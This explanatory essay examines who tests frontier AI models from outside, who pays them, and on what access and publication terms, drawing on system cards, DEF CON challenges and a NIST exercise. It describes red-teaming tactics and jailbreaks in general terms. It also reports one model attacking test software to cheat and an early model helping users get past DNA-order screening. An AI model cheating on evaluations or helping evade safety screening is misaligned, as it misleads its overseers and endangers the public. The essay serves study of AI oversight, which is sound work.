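# How much frontier AI safety relies on the goodwill of unpaid outside researchers

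## Who tests AI from outside, and on what terms

A frontier company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the world's best, so a company that stops improving its models is eventually no longer a frontier company.

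Frontier AI companies test their own models extensively, and they also learn of flaws from outside testers, meaning anyone who tests a model but isn't employed by its maker. These include hobbyists, professors, security researchers, nonprofit staff, hired specialists and civil servants. Some are unpaid, some draw a salary from a university or government, and some are paid by the company. How much frontier AI safety relies on goodwill depends on who these testers are and the terms they work under.

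### Why companies test, and what outsiders add

Before release, a company needs to know what a new model can do and whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop harmful use. A model that writes good software may also be good at breaking into other people's software, and the company has to test it to find out. The results help the company decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. The company normally summarises them in a system card, which it publishes alongside the model.

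Testing continues after release because the product keeps changing. Companies adjust the model and connect it to new tools, and customers use it in ways no tester anticipated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the test.

Outside testers bring independence. The company that judges whether a model is safe enough to sell also loses money by delaying its release, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

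Outsiders also know things that staff do not. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), four researchers at Microsoft, recall in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that social media companies first relied on their own engineers to spot harmful content, and that those engineers often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. Inviting outsiders does not solve this problem by itself. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but most of them came from cybersecurity or content moderation.

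The number of attempts also matters. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a rare failure may not show up in a short test. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 tries on average, a team that makes 1,000 tries has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and 50,000 tries raise the chance above 99 percent. (The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance on each try.) This calculation assumes that the tries are independent. Colleagues with the same training tend to try the same things, so a large crowd helps most when it is also varied.

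The effort put into a single test also affects its result. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) cites an experiment by UK AISI, the British government body that tests advanced AI. UK AISI set models to work on simulated computer networks and raised the amount of text they could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the top of the range, so a low score can mean that the tester stopped early.

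There is some evidence that outside testing leads to repairs. Brundage and colleagues note that UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems before release, which the companies then fixed. The companies also accept much of the argument for outside testing. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists confirmation of safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise among the benefits, but recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate".

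Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the computing infrastructure to test how dangerous an attacker could make a model through further training. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI therefore ran these tests itself when preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, and asked outsiders to criticise the methods and results.

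### Red teaming, evaluation, audit and bug bounty

Red teaming means testing a system for flaws by acting as its attacker. The US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own soldiers played the enemy. "Red" referred to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI companies took it from them.

An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how often it completes a task or refuses a request. OpenAI uses "evaluation" only for a single test and calls the wider judgement an "assessment", while Brundage and colleagues also use it for the study of the organisation that runs the model. Here, "evaluator" means an outside organisation that tests models or company practices.

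An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, and the auditor must be independent of the company. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" more strictly, as also requiring deep access to information that the company does not publish. They wrote that auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment for reports of flaws that fall within a published scope.

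Suppose a company announces that its chatbot will not help anyone break into a hospital's computers. An evaluator might send the chatbot 500 fixed requests for such help, count the refusals, and repeat the test on the next version. A red team would work without a fixed list and try what a real attacker might, such as posing as the hospital's own technicians or splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces, until something worked. An auditor would check the announcement against the company's records, to see whether the safeguard was running on the version customers use and whether the company followed its own rules when it approved the launch. With a bug bounty, the company would invite outsiders to look for ways around the safeguard and pay those who reported one that worked.

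The scope of a bounty determines which flaws outside researchers have a financial reason to look for. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers attacks in which planted text hijacks a model that is acting for a user, for instance while it browses the web, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten doesn't qualify, although a criminal could repeat it until it succeeded.

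### Five kinds of outside tester

Unpaid volunteers are the largest group of outside testers at any one moment. More than 2,000 people tried to provoke harmful answers from leading models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues see the appeal of such events, which attract people no company would think to hire, but they point out that volunteer work takes a lot of organising and has no obvious way to grow. Experts who accept a company's private invitation can also end up nearly unpaid, and Gillespie and colleagues describe their reward as "clout, API credits [prepaid use of the company's models], job opportunities, or bragging rights".

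Academics on university salaries test models as part of their research. They choose their own questions and expect to publish, but they often need more access to a model than a university budget covers. How much control they have over that extra access depends on who funds it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve African evaluation projects, classifies a philanthropic grant as money that the evaluator controls for the life of the grant. It classifies company credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the provider can withdraw them.

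Nonprofits funded by donations can keep specialised staff for years, which volunteers cannot do and academics seldom can. However, donations do not always pay for a nonprofit's tests. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no funding for other engagements. It discloses which arrangement applied in its public reports.

Paid contractors range from security firms and specialist evaluators to people who do piecework online. For an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers with no special training and told them to make its chatbot behave badly. Contractors are outsiders in that they are not employees, but the company sets their task and can decline to hire them again.

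Government institutes are publicly funded. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. Official status does not guarantee control over a test. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself.

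### Two meanings of "unpaid"

"Unpaid" can mean unpaid by the company or unpaid by anyone. A volunteer who spends a weekend attacking a chatbot is unpaid in both senses. Donors fund the salaries of staff at METR, an evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies. Taxpayers, not the company, pay the civil servants at UK AISI.

Companies get all of this testing free, but only some of it is done by volunteers, and governments and donors pay for the rest. Each source can fail for a different reason. Volunteers can get bored or need to earn a living, governments can cut budgets, and donors can move on to another cause. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, from Tech Policy Press, calls philanthropic support for this work "unpredictable and insufficient".

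An evaluator may also turn down company money to stay independent. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI evaluators could face the same risk because they have only a few possible clients.

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or credits, arguing that the field needs stable funding. Some assessors decline the payment. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result, but an evaluator who is paid in full for a damning report can still lose the next contract.

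Evaluators who take no money from an AI company can still feel pressure from it, because they need access to its next model. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, describe researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure and so have a reason to avoid findings that might lose them future access.

### Goodwill in two directions

Goodwill here means work or access that someone gives without being legally required or paid to. It can be self-interested. A student may report a flaw to build a reputation, and a company may open its model to testers because business customers like to know that someone has checked it.

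Outside testers and AI companies rely on each other's goodwill. A tester who finds a flaw works out how to reproduce it and tells the company, which could otherwise have learned of it from an attacker. Testers, in turn, need companies to give them access. Anyone can probe a public chatbot within its terms of use, but only the company can provide a model before release, a version without safeguards, or the internal records of its tests. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, likewise say that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Gillespie and colleagues add that volunteers also need companies' goodwill after the test, when the company decides whether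 to act on their findings.

The two directions do not always occur together:

| Outside tester | Usual source of pay | What the tester gives freely | What the company may give freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Nobody | Time and findings | Access for an event, a reply to the report |
| Academic | University or research grant | Findings | Credits, permission to test |
| Donation-funded nonprofit | Donors | Findings | Models before release, internal records |
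| Paid contractor | The company | Little beyond the contract | Little beyond the contract |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Findings | Models before release, where no law compels it |

### Four questions for every case

The cases below date from 2023 to 2026 and differ greatly in size and setting, but the same four questions apply to each.

1. **Who paid for the work?** The answer may be the company, a donor, a university, a government or nobody. Free use of a model counts as support even when no money changes hands.

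2. **Who controlled access?** Someone decided which version of the model the testers saw, for how long, and what they could publish. OpenAI's outside assessors, for example, sign non-disclosure agreements, contracts that limit what they may reveal, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Adan and colleagues separate control over the design of a test from control over the computers, models and money that it needs, because a tester can have the first without the second.

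3. **Who bore the legal risk?** Probing a model for flaws can look just like misusing it, and a tester may lose an account or face a legal threat. A negotiated agreement can settle this in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists legal protection among the four areas that such an agreement should cover, next to access, security and the evaluator's independence. A volunteer who finds a flaw at home usually has only the company's published terms.

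4. **What did the finding change?** A company might repair the flaw, delay a release, add a paragraph to a system card or do nothing, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams have found were ever fixed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published a list of the reviewers' recommendations that it had adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others.

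## Who tested recent models before release, and who paid them

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Public documents about these four launches name at least six outside organisations that tested a model or supplied a test. Two of the six took no money from the AI companies. The British government funds UK AISI, and METR worked with Anthropic under unpaid agreements. OpenAI may have paid any of the other four.

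| Outside organisation | Launches | Subject of the tests | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Hacking ability, unwanted behaviour | British government |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Ability to do AI research | Donors |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological dangers | Varies: some companies cover its costs |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Unwanted behaviour | Unclear |
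| Gray Swan | GPT-6 Astra | Resistance to planted instructions | Unclear |
| Sequitur Research | GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated laboratory work | Unclear |

"Unclear" here means that OpenAI probably offered payment, because its stated policy is to offer it to every assessor, but we can't tell from the policy who accepted. Judging only by incentives, Gray Swan was more likely to accept than a nonprofit that wants to look independent, because it is a business that develops automated tools for attacking AI systems.

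Google uses some of the same testers. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named UK AISI and Apollo, along with two companies, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

A list of organisations also leaves out people who contribute to a test without running it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of the Bio-Probe test, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The model could have learned answers from the internet during training, so OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The description does not cover what the academics received in return.

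Other outsiders write tests that companies then run themselves. The security firm Irregular helped write 23 private hacking challenges for Anthropic's cybersecurity testing, according to *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems that OpenAI describes as academic. OpenAI took the hardest problems and planted a second prize in the software that ran the test, to see whether a model struggling with them would cheat by attacking that software. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, did so in 55.4 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

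### One launch: GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The company had concluded that the model reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The model also reached the lower "High" level for biology and for speeding up AI research.

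SecureBio had the model for about three weeks before the public did. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

- **October 26:** SecureBio received access.
- **October 30:** It sent OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- **November 6:** OpenAI supplied updated versions that were candidates for release.
- **November 13:** SecureBio delivered its final report.
- **November 17:** OpenAI released the model.
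- **December 2:** SecureBio published its findings.

SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. SecureBio tested several versions of the same model with different safeguards. When a chatbot user makes a dangerous request, either the model itself refuses or a classifier, a separate program that monitors the conversation, blocks it. Testers who see only the finished product can't easily tell whether the model would have refused without the classifier, so SecureBio received one version with the biological classifiers off and another, which it calls "railfree", with no biological safeguards.

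Companies that make DNA to order screen the requested sequences for dangerous ones. The main finding came from a test of whether a model will help someone get past this screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, even with the classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping. This is safer than full cooperation, but it still teaches a method that the user could apply to the original sequence.

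After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. The versions with the full public safeguards had already been refusing them, so an ordinary user would probably not have encountered the problem. SecureBio argues that the problem still mattered because attackers can sometimes trick a classifier and OpenAI can switch classifiers off for customers it trusts. The new version's perfect score on the test that exposed the fault also does not establish how it would respond to the same requests in another form.

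SecureBio also tested the model on practical virology questions. The version with classifiers off scored about 61 percent, against 21.6 percent for human experts. The model's score excludes questions it refused, so it reflects the model's knowledge, not how much help a member of the public could get from it.

UK AISI tested the same model for hacking ability, with its cybersecurity safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike most such exercises, Zero Energy has no planted weakness, and its design passed a security review, so a model has to find a way in that the designers did not know about. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found one. UK AISI published this result on December 1, two weeks after the launch.

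The institute also contributed to the system card's chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, discusses that contribution under the heading "Misaligned!"

OpenAI reported that it had itself found that the new models had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, and that it had adjusted when they refuse. Outside testing supplemented a large internal effort, so not every safeguard that changed before the launch was due to outsiders.

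For this launch, OpenAI controlled access, and SecureBio's finding led to a fix before release. British taxpayers paid for UK AISI's work, while OpenAI, donors or the testers themselves may have paid for the rest of the testing. The legal risk depended on the testers' contracts.

### What a system card leaves out

"External testing" in a system card can mean very different amounts of testing. In its card of September 1, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1, the more restricted version of Mythos 5.1, posed a low risk of automating AI research. It added that external testing by METR had produced consistent findings. A reader might assume that METR ran a long series of trials.

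In its own summary, which the card also includes, METR (2026) instead says that it based its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic and background knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR then ran a few of its own tests over 10 business days. One was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

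Relying on Anthropic's information may have been a sensible use of the ten days, since a company's internal records can reveal more about AI research than a short test can. METR also disclosed what it relied on. But if Anthropic's scores were wrong, METR's conclusion could be wrong too, so its agreement with Anthropic is weaker confirmation than a fully separate test would be. Anthropic had used almost the same wording about METR in its card for Mythos 5 that June.

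The version tested can also differ from the one that customers get. METR (2026) says it tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. It dates its observations to September 23, nearly seven weeks before it published its summary on November 9. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It considered full automation of AI research unlikely, but said it was uncertain.

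METR drafted each summary, and Anthropic could then review and edit it. METR signed off on the final text, which gave it a chance to object to changes. Readers see only the final text, so they can't tell whether any edits by Anthropic softened METR's conclusions.

Payment matters for judging independence, including by the companies' own standards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. An outsider cannot check the second condition without knowing how much an evaluator earns from the company and what share of its income that is. Evaluators currently provide the best information. METR puts a note about payment and editing at the top of each summary, and SecureBio reviews its work against AEF-1, a transparency standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

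### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

OpenAI published the most detailed account of such arrangements in November 2025. It described three forms of outside assessment.

In the most independent form of testing, an outside organisation applies its own methods to an early version of a model. Outside organisations tested whether GPT-5 could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Some received versions with fewer safeguards. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

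In a methodology review, such as the one for gpt-oss, outsiders check OpenAI's own tests instead of running new ones, so they depend on the evidence the company shares.

OpenAI calls the third form "subject-matter expert probing". For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of biology experts a model that never refuses and asked them to try their own scenarios. The experts then gave separate scores for how much the answers would help someone like themselves and a novice. The method draws on practical experience that a fixed list of questions lacks, but it also relies on experts guessing what a novice would find useful, and they can forget what novices don't know.

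OpenAI offers compensation for all of this work, but may provide it as credits, which are worth less than cash to an evaluator because they can't be used to pay salaries. By default, assessors receive models intended for the public, and OpenAI decides when a question justifies deeper access.

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, which set out what assessors may reveal. The excerpts are illustrations, so the terms may differ from one assessor to another. One excerpt allows assessors to use their results for research, teaching and academic publication under three conditions:

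- The use must not be commercial.
- It must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand.
- OpenAI must approve the publication in writing before it appears.

That excerpt treats an unreleased model and all its outputs as confidential. A model counts as unreleased if it is not public on the day the assessor proposes to publish. Suppose an assessor discovers in October that an unreleased model gives dangerous advice, and OpenAI releases the model in November. The finding is confidential in October. In November the model no longer counts as unreleased, but the assessor still needs written approval to publish. If OpenAI never releases the model, for instance because the finding was so alarming, the results remain confidential unless OpenAI permits publication.

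OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause is broader. It requires approval without limiting the grounds for refusal or setting a deadline for an answer. A company could therefore delay a critical report without rejecting it, although OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that came out after its review.

Another excerpt defines confidential information to include the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. An assessor bound by that wording could not reveal its fee without OpenAI's permission, which may be one reason payments are hard to trace.

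A further excerpt allows researchers to publish noncommercial research without approval if the results come from a publicly available version of the model. A researcher who found a flaw before release could repeat the test on the public version and publish that result if the flaw was still there. The general duty of confidentiality also ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. AI changes so quickly that the finding would have little practical use by then.

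These contracts protect an assessor from being accused of probing a model without permission, but an assessor who publishes too early could be sued for breach of contract. The company is in an easier position because it learns immediately of any flaw the assessor finds and can choose when to discuss it.

Some evidence suggests that assessors can publish unwelcome results under such terms. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. In the same report, SecureBio thanks OpenAI's safety team "for the opportunity" to test the model, a service OpenAI was free to decline.

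### Broader measurements

System cards cover a few launches by a few companies. Two studies from 2025 looked at more developers.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed scoring guide to assess 16 companies' public disclosures against eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The commitment with the lowest average score, 17 percent, was protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment.

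Companies also scored low on third-party reporting, their commitment to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example through bounties, contests or prizes. This commitment is the most relevant to goodwill because such incentives give outsiders a reason to report flaws. However, the scores measure public disclosure, so a company that rewarded researchers privately would score the same as one that ignored them.

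*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models with 183 post-release evaluations from other sources, and also drew on interviews with developers. It covered social impacts including bias, privacy, environmental effects and the treatment of workers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and rigorously than developers did.

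Outsiders could not fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, how much training cost and who did the content moderation. Developers said in interviews that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. The study identifies who did the evaluations but not who paid for them, so the outside work may have come from salaried professors as well as volunteers.

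### Which parts companies pay for

AI companies mainly fund tests that help them decide whether a model is safe to release. They have a commercial reason to learn about biological and hacking dangers before a launch, and a specialist can save them from an expensive mistake. OpenAI offers to pay for this work, and Anthropic gives METR model access and staff time. The companies do not pay for UK AISI's or METR's analyses, which are among the most prominent outside contributions to recent system cards.

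Companies have less reason to pay for research into a model's social effects after release, because the results may embarrass them and come too late to inform the launch. Outsiders do much of this work, and their money most likely comes from universities, grants and donations.

Even a well-funded evaluator gets only as much access as the company allows. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but had only 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. SecureBio had even less time with GPT-5.5, receiving two early versions on April 2, 2026, and losing access on April 9.

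## Volunteers at DEF CON and in the NIST exercise

A volunteer has less leverage over an AI company than METR or SecureBio does. In 2023 and 2024, the US government used its own leverage to help volunteers by backing events where the public could attack AI models with the developers' permission.

### The 2023 challenge at DEF CON

In August 2023, three groups ran the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON in Las Vegas: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, a nonprofit that works to widen access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, Rumman Chowdhury's testing organisation. Their Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as the makers of the models tested. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

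CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the companies joined only after the White House got involved, and that they set conditions. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, described the agreements with them as "more constraining than I'd like". Participants could not see which company's model they were attacking.

The volunteers gave the companies testing on a scale they could not easily match themselves. Anthropic already had a large evaluation team, but its policy official Michael Sellitto told CyberScoop that "one thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale".

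Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible. The tasks included making the model get a calculation wrong, invent a place, recommend bad security habits, or reveal a hidden credit card number. The tasks followed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles for protecting the public. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation to judges, who awarded points.

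Over two and a half days, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations. About 2,500 volunteers queued on the first day for the organisers' 156 laptops.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions. They also show that volunteers spread their effort unevenly, with 2,350 conversations on the credit card task but only 191 on a task about inconsistent treatment of minority and majority groups. A company could have learned far more from the event about the first problem than about the second.

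Whether some attempts counted as successes depended on the judges' values. In a task about ranking groups of people, one participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society. Chowdhury, also a judge, disagreed because the chance to become a doctor is not random.

Almost all participants were unpaid, though the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500, which NVIDIA donated. If every participant used one full session, they did about 1,870 hours of testing in total, and the prizes were worth about $7 per hour. The winner, a Stanford student named Cody Ho, said the work was "just really fun". Public money and donations covered some of the other costs. The National Science Foundation supported the event, and SeedAI flew in 220 community college students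 from 18 states.

Participants faced little legal risk because the companies had agreed to the attacks. The organisers worried more about distressing content. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes an earlier trial in which someone told a model the ages of their children and it responded with a detailed kidnapping story.

### What the 2023 findings changed

The organisers published a transparency report in 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary and main findings:

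- Successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. A filter strict enough to stop them might therefore also block many legitimate requests.
- People could lead a model to a false answer by accident, simply by chatting about their own views and circumstances.
- The models did not push users towards more extreme views. They usually matched the hostility of the request, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation down.

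The second finding matters most to people who will never try to attack a chatbot. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives the example of a model that wrote about Qatar's large iron ore reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Chowdhury, one of the report's authors, thought companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

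The data could not show which companies had the safer models, because the published conversations carried no company names and the models were not comparable. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra filters. Staff from Cohere and Google helped write the report, which describes its analysis as independent, and every partner company received the text for review before publication.

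The report's summary and main findings do not mention any fix that a company made because of the event. Companies may have made some without announcing them. The missing labels would make it hard for an outsider to connect a later fix to something a volunteer found in Las Vegas.

The volunteers' work did have other uses. Humane Intelligence published the conversations for researchers and later used them to set up a bug bounty. The report also suggested that companies could turn the data into a benchmark for testing new models.

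### The 2024 edition

The second challenge, in August 2024, was smaller and demanded more of its participants. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "less flashy and more procedural". The only target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which is a nonprofit and not a frontier company. The institute's staff and their partners describe the event in *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024).

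| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, mostly from large companies | OLMo and its safety filter |
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Task | Complete any of 21 set tasks in 50 minutes | Show where the model falls short of its documentation, over two days |
| Proof | A conversation that the judges accept | Evidence of a systematic failure |
| Reward | Graphics processors for the top three | Mostly $50 or $500 per accepted report |

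The organisers deliberately put overambitious claims in OLMo's documentation and challenged the hackers to disprove them. Participants had to write a flaw report, a structured account of what was wrong and how the evidence showed it. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, then judged whether the flaw was important, the evidence was good enough and the behaviour contradicted the documentation.

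A single bad answer was usually not enough to disprove a claim in the documentation. Suppose a filter is documented as stopping 95 percent of harmful requests. One harmful answer does not contradict that, since the filter is expected to miss some. But if 40 out of 100 requests about one subject get through, the claim is wrong for that subject and the developer knows where to look. Participants could not report only their successes, because the system recorded every prompt and answer.

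Many hackers were used to conventional computer security, where one working attack is often enough to prove that a weakness exists. At first they submitted single examples, and the panel sent most reports back. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 payment for interesting single examples and kept the $500 payment for systematic flaws. By the end of the day, it had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, because so many people had submitted them.

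One security engineer found both the original standard and the later change frustrating, but kept working and earned $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 that the organisers paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe that this participant would have given up without the early $50 payments, and would not have gone on to the larger prizes without the stricter rule. Shared equally, the $7,400 would have come to about $15 per person, which is far from a wage.

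OLMo's documentation seemed to support using the model for legal advice, but a policy researcher's report showed that some of the advice it readily gave was false. The panel changed the documentation during the event to rule out that use. While processing other reports, staff discovered that the safety filter was set more permissively than they had expected.

Changing the documentation warns careful users but does not change the model, though McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and its filter to benefit from the reports. Outsiders can see what changed by comparing the documentation from before and after the event, which nobody could do in 2023.

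Reviewing the reports took a lot of staff time. The panel received 200 of them, compared judging each one to a small peer review, and needed experts on hand for subjects such as law. The 2023 event produced 32 times as many submissions, so a company would need a large team to give every volunteer a careful answer at that scale.

It would also need to state clearly what its model is for. Cattell has argued that public red teaming is impossible while that documentation remains fragmented, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. The organisers solved this problem for OLMo by writing new documentation for the event.

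### The NIST exercise

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance that companies use to manage AI risks. In August 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence began recruiting people to test AI office software. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reports that the first round was open to anyone in the United States and that Humane Intelligence asked companies to donate access to their models.

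*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the online round. They tried to make one application reveal the plots of television programmes, another give unsafe food advice and a third make factual errors about travel. These tasks were harmless substitutes for serious ones. According to NIST (2025), the television plots stood in for private or dangerous information.

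The organisers chose people for the second round from the 30 highest scorers. One of them, who has a doctorate in the humanities, had called the online round "really fun and valuable work" in a blog post, *Red Teaming*. In a later post, *Red Teaming 2*, the participant wrote that developers now had to worry about humanities graduates with the skills to break their models.

The second round took place in October 2024 at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. WIRED reported on it in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises that reporting. It puts the number of researchers at about 40, somewhat more than the organisers' figure suggests. Over two days they tested four systems:

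- Llama, Meta's openly available language model
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
- Synthesia's generator of video avatars
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco

The exercise covered only companies that had applied to take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them.

The researchers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. They got Llama to give information about joining terrorist groups, and other systems to disclose personal data or help with cyberattacks. The number does not measure how unsafe each system was, because it depends on how the teams counted and how long they spent on each target.

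The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance. The researchers organised their attacks around six risk categories from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's framework for the risks of generative AI, and reportedly found some of them too vague to use. That criticism could have been more useful to the agency than any single attack, since organisations apply the framework to many systems that nobody tested in Arlington.

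### The report that NIST did not publish

The participants wrote up their findings, but the report never came out. In a 2025 post, *unofficial publication*, the humanities scholar confirmed this, noted that the date had been January 2025, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions". Donald Trump returned to the presidency that month.

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

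The political explanation therefore rests largely on anonymous sources, though the timing fits. Opposition to red teaming itself is a less likely reason, because the Trump administration's July 2025 AI action plan called for the same kind of testing. The plan also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework. CAISI, part of NIST, later worked with Gray Swan on a competition to attack AI agents and describes it in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

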